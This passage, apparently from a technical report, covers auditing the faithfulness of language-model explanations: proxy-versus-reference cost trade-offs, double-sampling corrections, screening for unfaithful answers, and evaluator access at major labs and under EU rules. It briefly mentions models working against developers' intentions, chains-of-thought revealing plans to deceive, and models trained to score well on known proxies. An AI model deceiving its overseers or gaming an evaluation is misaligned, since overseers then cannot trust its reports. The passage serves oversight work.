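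Liu, Yu and colleagues avoided the problem for short written answers by using a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then measuring how similar the new answer was to the original. This lets LIME and KernelSHAP work from text alone, but it measures something different from CC-SHAP, because a rewritten explanation can stay similar in meaning even when the original wording has become much less probable. The method was also expensive on the models of the time. The researchers put the cost of 50 LIME explanations on GPT-4o, with 1,000 runs each, at over $100, so 10,000 explanations would cost more than $20,000.

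Text-only tests lose some of their price advantage on reasoning models. Generating two 3,000-token replies per question costs $66 for 10,000 questions at DeepSeek V3's output price of $1.10 per million tokens, and a judge adds about $48 at the price Young paid. The total, about $114, is slightly more than LOO costs on short explanations. Text-only tests also cost more when insertions rarely change the answer. On ComVE, for example, it can take about 7,100 insertions to get 100 changed answers.

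### Correcting each model's average

When the reference measure is still too expensive to run on everything, the auditor can work in two stages. First, the proxy scores all N answers from every model. Then the reference measure scores a random subsample of n answers from every model. The corrected average for one model is

$$\hat R=\bar R_n+\beta\,(\bar P_N-\bar P_n)$$

Here R̄ₙ and P̄ₙ are the average reference and proxy scores on the subsample, and P̄_N is the average proxy score on all the answers. The slope β is how much the reference score tends to rise when the proxy score rises by one. Survey statisticians call this method double sampling.

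The correction works as follows in the earlier example of two models. Model A averages 0.50 on the reference measure and 0.45 on the proxy, while model B averages 0.45 and 0.48, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. Suppose A's subsample averages 0.51 on the reference measure and 0.46 on the proxy, and B's averages 0.44 and 0.47. With a slope of 1, A's corrected average is 0.51 + (0.45 − 0.46) = 0.50 and B's is 0.44 + (0.48 − 0.47) = 0.45, so A correctly ranks above B.

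A single calibration for all models would not have fixed this. The proxy is 0.05 too low on A and 0.03 too high on B, so on average it is 0.01 too low. Adding 0.01 to both scores gives 0.46 for A and 0.49 for B, and B still leads. Fitting the calibration on more models would estimate the average error better, but the ranking depends on how far each model's error is from that average. The two-stage method measures the error separately for each model. An error common to all of a model's answers appears in both P̄_N and P̄ₙ, so it cancels.

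To see how precise the corrected average is, split each reference score into a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder e:

$$R=\alpha+\beta P+e$$

If ρ is the output-level correlation between the two measures and σ² is the variance of the reference scores, the best slope gives the predicted part a variance of ρ²σ² and the remainder a variance of (1 − ρ²)σ². Substituting this into the formula for the corrected average gives α + βP̄_N + ēₙ. The predicted part is averaged over all N answers and only the remainder depends on the small subsample, so

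$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho^2}{N}+\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.8, N = 10,000 and n = 200, the bracket is 0.64/10,000 + 0.36/200 = 0.001864. To get the same precision from the reference measure alone, an auditor would have to score 1/0.001864, or about 536, answers. The gain depends heavily on the correlation, since this number falls to 265 at ρ = 0.5 and rises to 1,731 at ρ = 0.95.

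In the earlier calculation for e-SNLI, reducing the standard error of the difference between two models to 0.01 took 800 reference scores per model. Adding 10,000 proxy scores that have a correlation of 0.8 with the reference scores reduces this to 304. At four minutes per reference score, that is 20 hours per model instead of 53.

The auditor should estimate β from each model's subsample rather than assume it is 1. If the proxy's scores are twice as spread out as the reference scores, setting β to 1 makes the estimate only as precise as one from about 112 reference scores, fewer than the 200 the auditor already has. The subsample also has to be random. If the auditor leaves out long answers because they take too long to score, and the proxy makes different errors on them, the correction will be wrong.

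### When the proxy saves money

A proxy that costs half as much as the reference measure sounds like a good deal, but for estimating a model's average it is usually a waste. Let c be the proxy's cost as a share of the reference measure's. With the best split of a fixed budget, the variance of the two-stage estimate is proportional to

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\sqrt{c}\right)^2$$

On the same scale, spending the whole budget on the reference measure gives 1. The proxy therefore helps only if

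$$\rho>\frac{2\sqrt{c}}{1+c}$$

At the prices in the table, LOO costs half as much as CC-SHAP, so it is worth using instead only if its output-level correlation with CC-SHAP is above 0.94. The threshold is 0.89 for integrated gradients and only 0.24 for gradient × input, because it costs so little. LIME with 500 copies costs more than CC-SHAP, so it isn't worth using at any correlation.

LOO is easier to justify when the Shapley values are better sampled. If the reference measure uses 2,048 coalitions, LOO takes about 5% as much compute and is worth using when its correlation with the reference is above 0.42. AttriBoT's shortcuts would lower that threshold further, although the approximate ones may also lower the correlation.

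The savings are also limited, because the auditor must still use the reference measure to estimate the remainder e, even if the proxy is free. At a correlation of 0.8, the auditor needs at least 36% of the reference scores required without a proxy, and at 0.5, at least 75%. If a proxy agrees with CC-SHAP as poorly as LIME and integrated gradients agreed with each other, the two-stage estimate will still be correct on average, but the proxy will contribute almost nothing to it. The correction also can't fix a reference measure that works on some models and not on others.

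### Finding the unfaithful answers

An auditor who wants to find individual suspicious answers has to run the proxy on every answer, so the cost rule above doesn't apply. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and the reference measure would classify 500 of the explanations as unfaithful. A proxy with 80% recall flags 400 of these. If it also flags 10% of the other 9,500, it adds 950 false alarms, and about 30% of the 1,350 flags are correct.

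The auditor can identify the false alarms by running the reference measure on every flagged answer, which takes 90 hours at four minutes each. The 100 missed answers are harder to find. They make up 1.2% of the 8,650 answers that the proxy didn't flag, so checking the flagged answers won't reveal them.

The auditor therefore needs a random sample of unflagged answers too. A sample of 100 has a 31% chance of containing no missed cases. With 300, the chance falls to 3%, and the auditor would expect to find three or four. If the sample contains three, the 95% interval for the total number missed runs from about 18 to 250, so the proxy's recall could be anywhere from 62% to 96%. That range is wide, but it rules out the proxy missing most unfaithful explanations.

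The 200 answers from the two-stage design already include about 173 unflagged ones, so the auditor only has to add 127 more. In total, the auditor scores 1,650 answers with the reference measure, which takes 110 hours. Scoring all 10,000 would take 667 hours.

Counting flags is a bad way to compare models. Suppose a second model also has 500 unfaithful explanations among 10,000, but on this model the proxy has a recall of 60% and flags only 5% of the faithful ones. It flags 775 answers, compared with 1,350 for the first model, so the second model looks nearly twice as faithful. Checking the flagged answers confirms 300 unfaithful explanations for the second model and 400 for the first, so the second still looks more faithful. The totals are equal, at 500 each, only after adding the estimated misses, which are 200 for the second model and 100 for the first.

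Screening also becomes much less efficient when unfaithful explanations are rare. If 50 of 10,000 explanations were unfaithful, a proxy with the original error rates would flag 1,035 answers, only 40 of them correctly. It may then be better to raise the cut-off and accept a lower recall, provided the auditor re-estimates the number of misses.

### Who can run which measure in late 2026

Anyone with enough hardware can run every measure in the table on an open-weight model. For closed models, the choice of measure depends on what the developer agrees to, and these agreements are changing quickly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company and acknowledged that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

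Raw chains-of-thought are the easiest useful thing for a developer to share. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. That is enough for hint tests on the full chain, but not for LOO or CC-SHAP.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. If those teams can run their own code on a model, METR could presumably run attribution methods.

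OpenAI's programme, which began in November, gives four organisations narrower tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's terms, under which assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Checkpoints and source code are in principle enough for gradients and activation patching. But the tasks differ:

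- Apollo Research will examine whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether their reasoning would give them away.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, partly by sampling from its checkpoints.
- Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

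Goodfire looks best placed to run activation patching, but it is also the one assessor that writes mainly for readers inside the company. Apollo's question about reasoning comes closest to faithfulness but is still different, because a chain-of-thought could reveal a plan to deceive and still misdescribe how the model reached most of its other answers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, read raw chains-of-thought and run some of their own tools. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access, and the agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An audit under these terms could rank such a model but not publish its place in the ranking.

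Critics think the programme falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects to the narrow scopes and the limits on talking to employees. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A faithfulness audit depends less on talking to staff than on permission to rerun a model on thousands of altered prompts and record the probabilities.

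Permission to run the measures on a model may be easier to get than the model's weights. The developer could offer a service that takes a prompt and a fixed text and returns the log-probability of each token in that text. The auditor could compute LOO, LIME and CC-SHAP from these log-probabilities alone, without seeing the weights. The developer could also run the auditor's code itself, but the auditor would then need a way to check which model produced the numbers.

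Ranking models from different companies is harder to arrange than auditing one model. The auditor has to use the same measure on every model, so they can use only measures that work with the least access any developer grants. If one company allowed access to gradients and another only to text, the auditor would have to rank their models with text-only tests. METR has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but they cover different questions.

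Regulators may eventually be able to demand more. The European Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an API or by further technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The article doesn't mention gradients or output probabilities by name, so what counts as "further technical means" will probably be decided case by case.

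The European Commission's AI Office is still working out the details. It has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, described in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office also asks experts for input on embedded evaluations of models that pose systemic risk in the Commission's *Call for participants*.

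Developers' own model reports are not a substitute for these audits. Anthropic's February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested whether explanations were faithful by checking whether the chain-of-thought acknowledged a hint. Because this test uses only text, it can't show whether the same parts of the prompt drove the answer and the explanation.

### What the audit report should disclose

Readers first need to know what the auditor could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example, though on a different subject. It opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and a table lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Before starting the assessment, METR had secured the right to disclose this.

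Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI granted or declined, and document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. An auditor should negotiate these rights at the start, because a developer has less reason to grant them once it has seen an unfavourable result.

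The audit report should name the reference measure and give its diagnosticity on each model. It should describe the proxy in enough detail for someone else to repeat it: the filler that replaced deleted words, the number of coalitions or gradient steps, how the prompt was divided, and whether a text search covered the chain-of-thought or only the final answer. It should also name the software that ran each model, since the same model can give different answers in different software.

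Each model then needs its own entry. The entry for model A in the example above would include the 10,000 proxy scores and 200 reference scores, the correlation of 0.80 between them, the proxy average of 0.45 and the corrected average of 0.50. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per answer, the 95% interval for the corrected average is 0.483 to 0.517. Publishing both averages lets readers see how far off the proxy was for each model and whether the correction changed the ranking. If the data can't show which of two models scores higher, the report should give them the same rank.

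If the auditors also screened individual answers, they should report how many they flagged, how many of those flags the reference measure confirmed, and the size and results of the sample of unflagged answers. They should also report whether the developer knew the proxy in advance, because a developer can train a model to score well on it.

Saved prompts, answers and scores let other researchers check the calculations, but they may not be enough to repeat the audit. Reproducing a test may require a model's weights, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, noted in remarks reported by EconoTimes. If a developer's redactions remove the reference scores for one model, readers can't check that model's correction. The report should then leave the model out of the ranking, because its proxy score alone can't show where it belongs.
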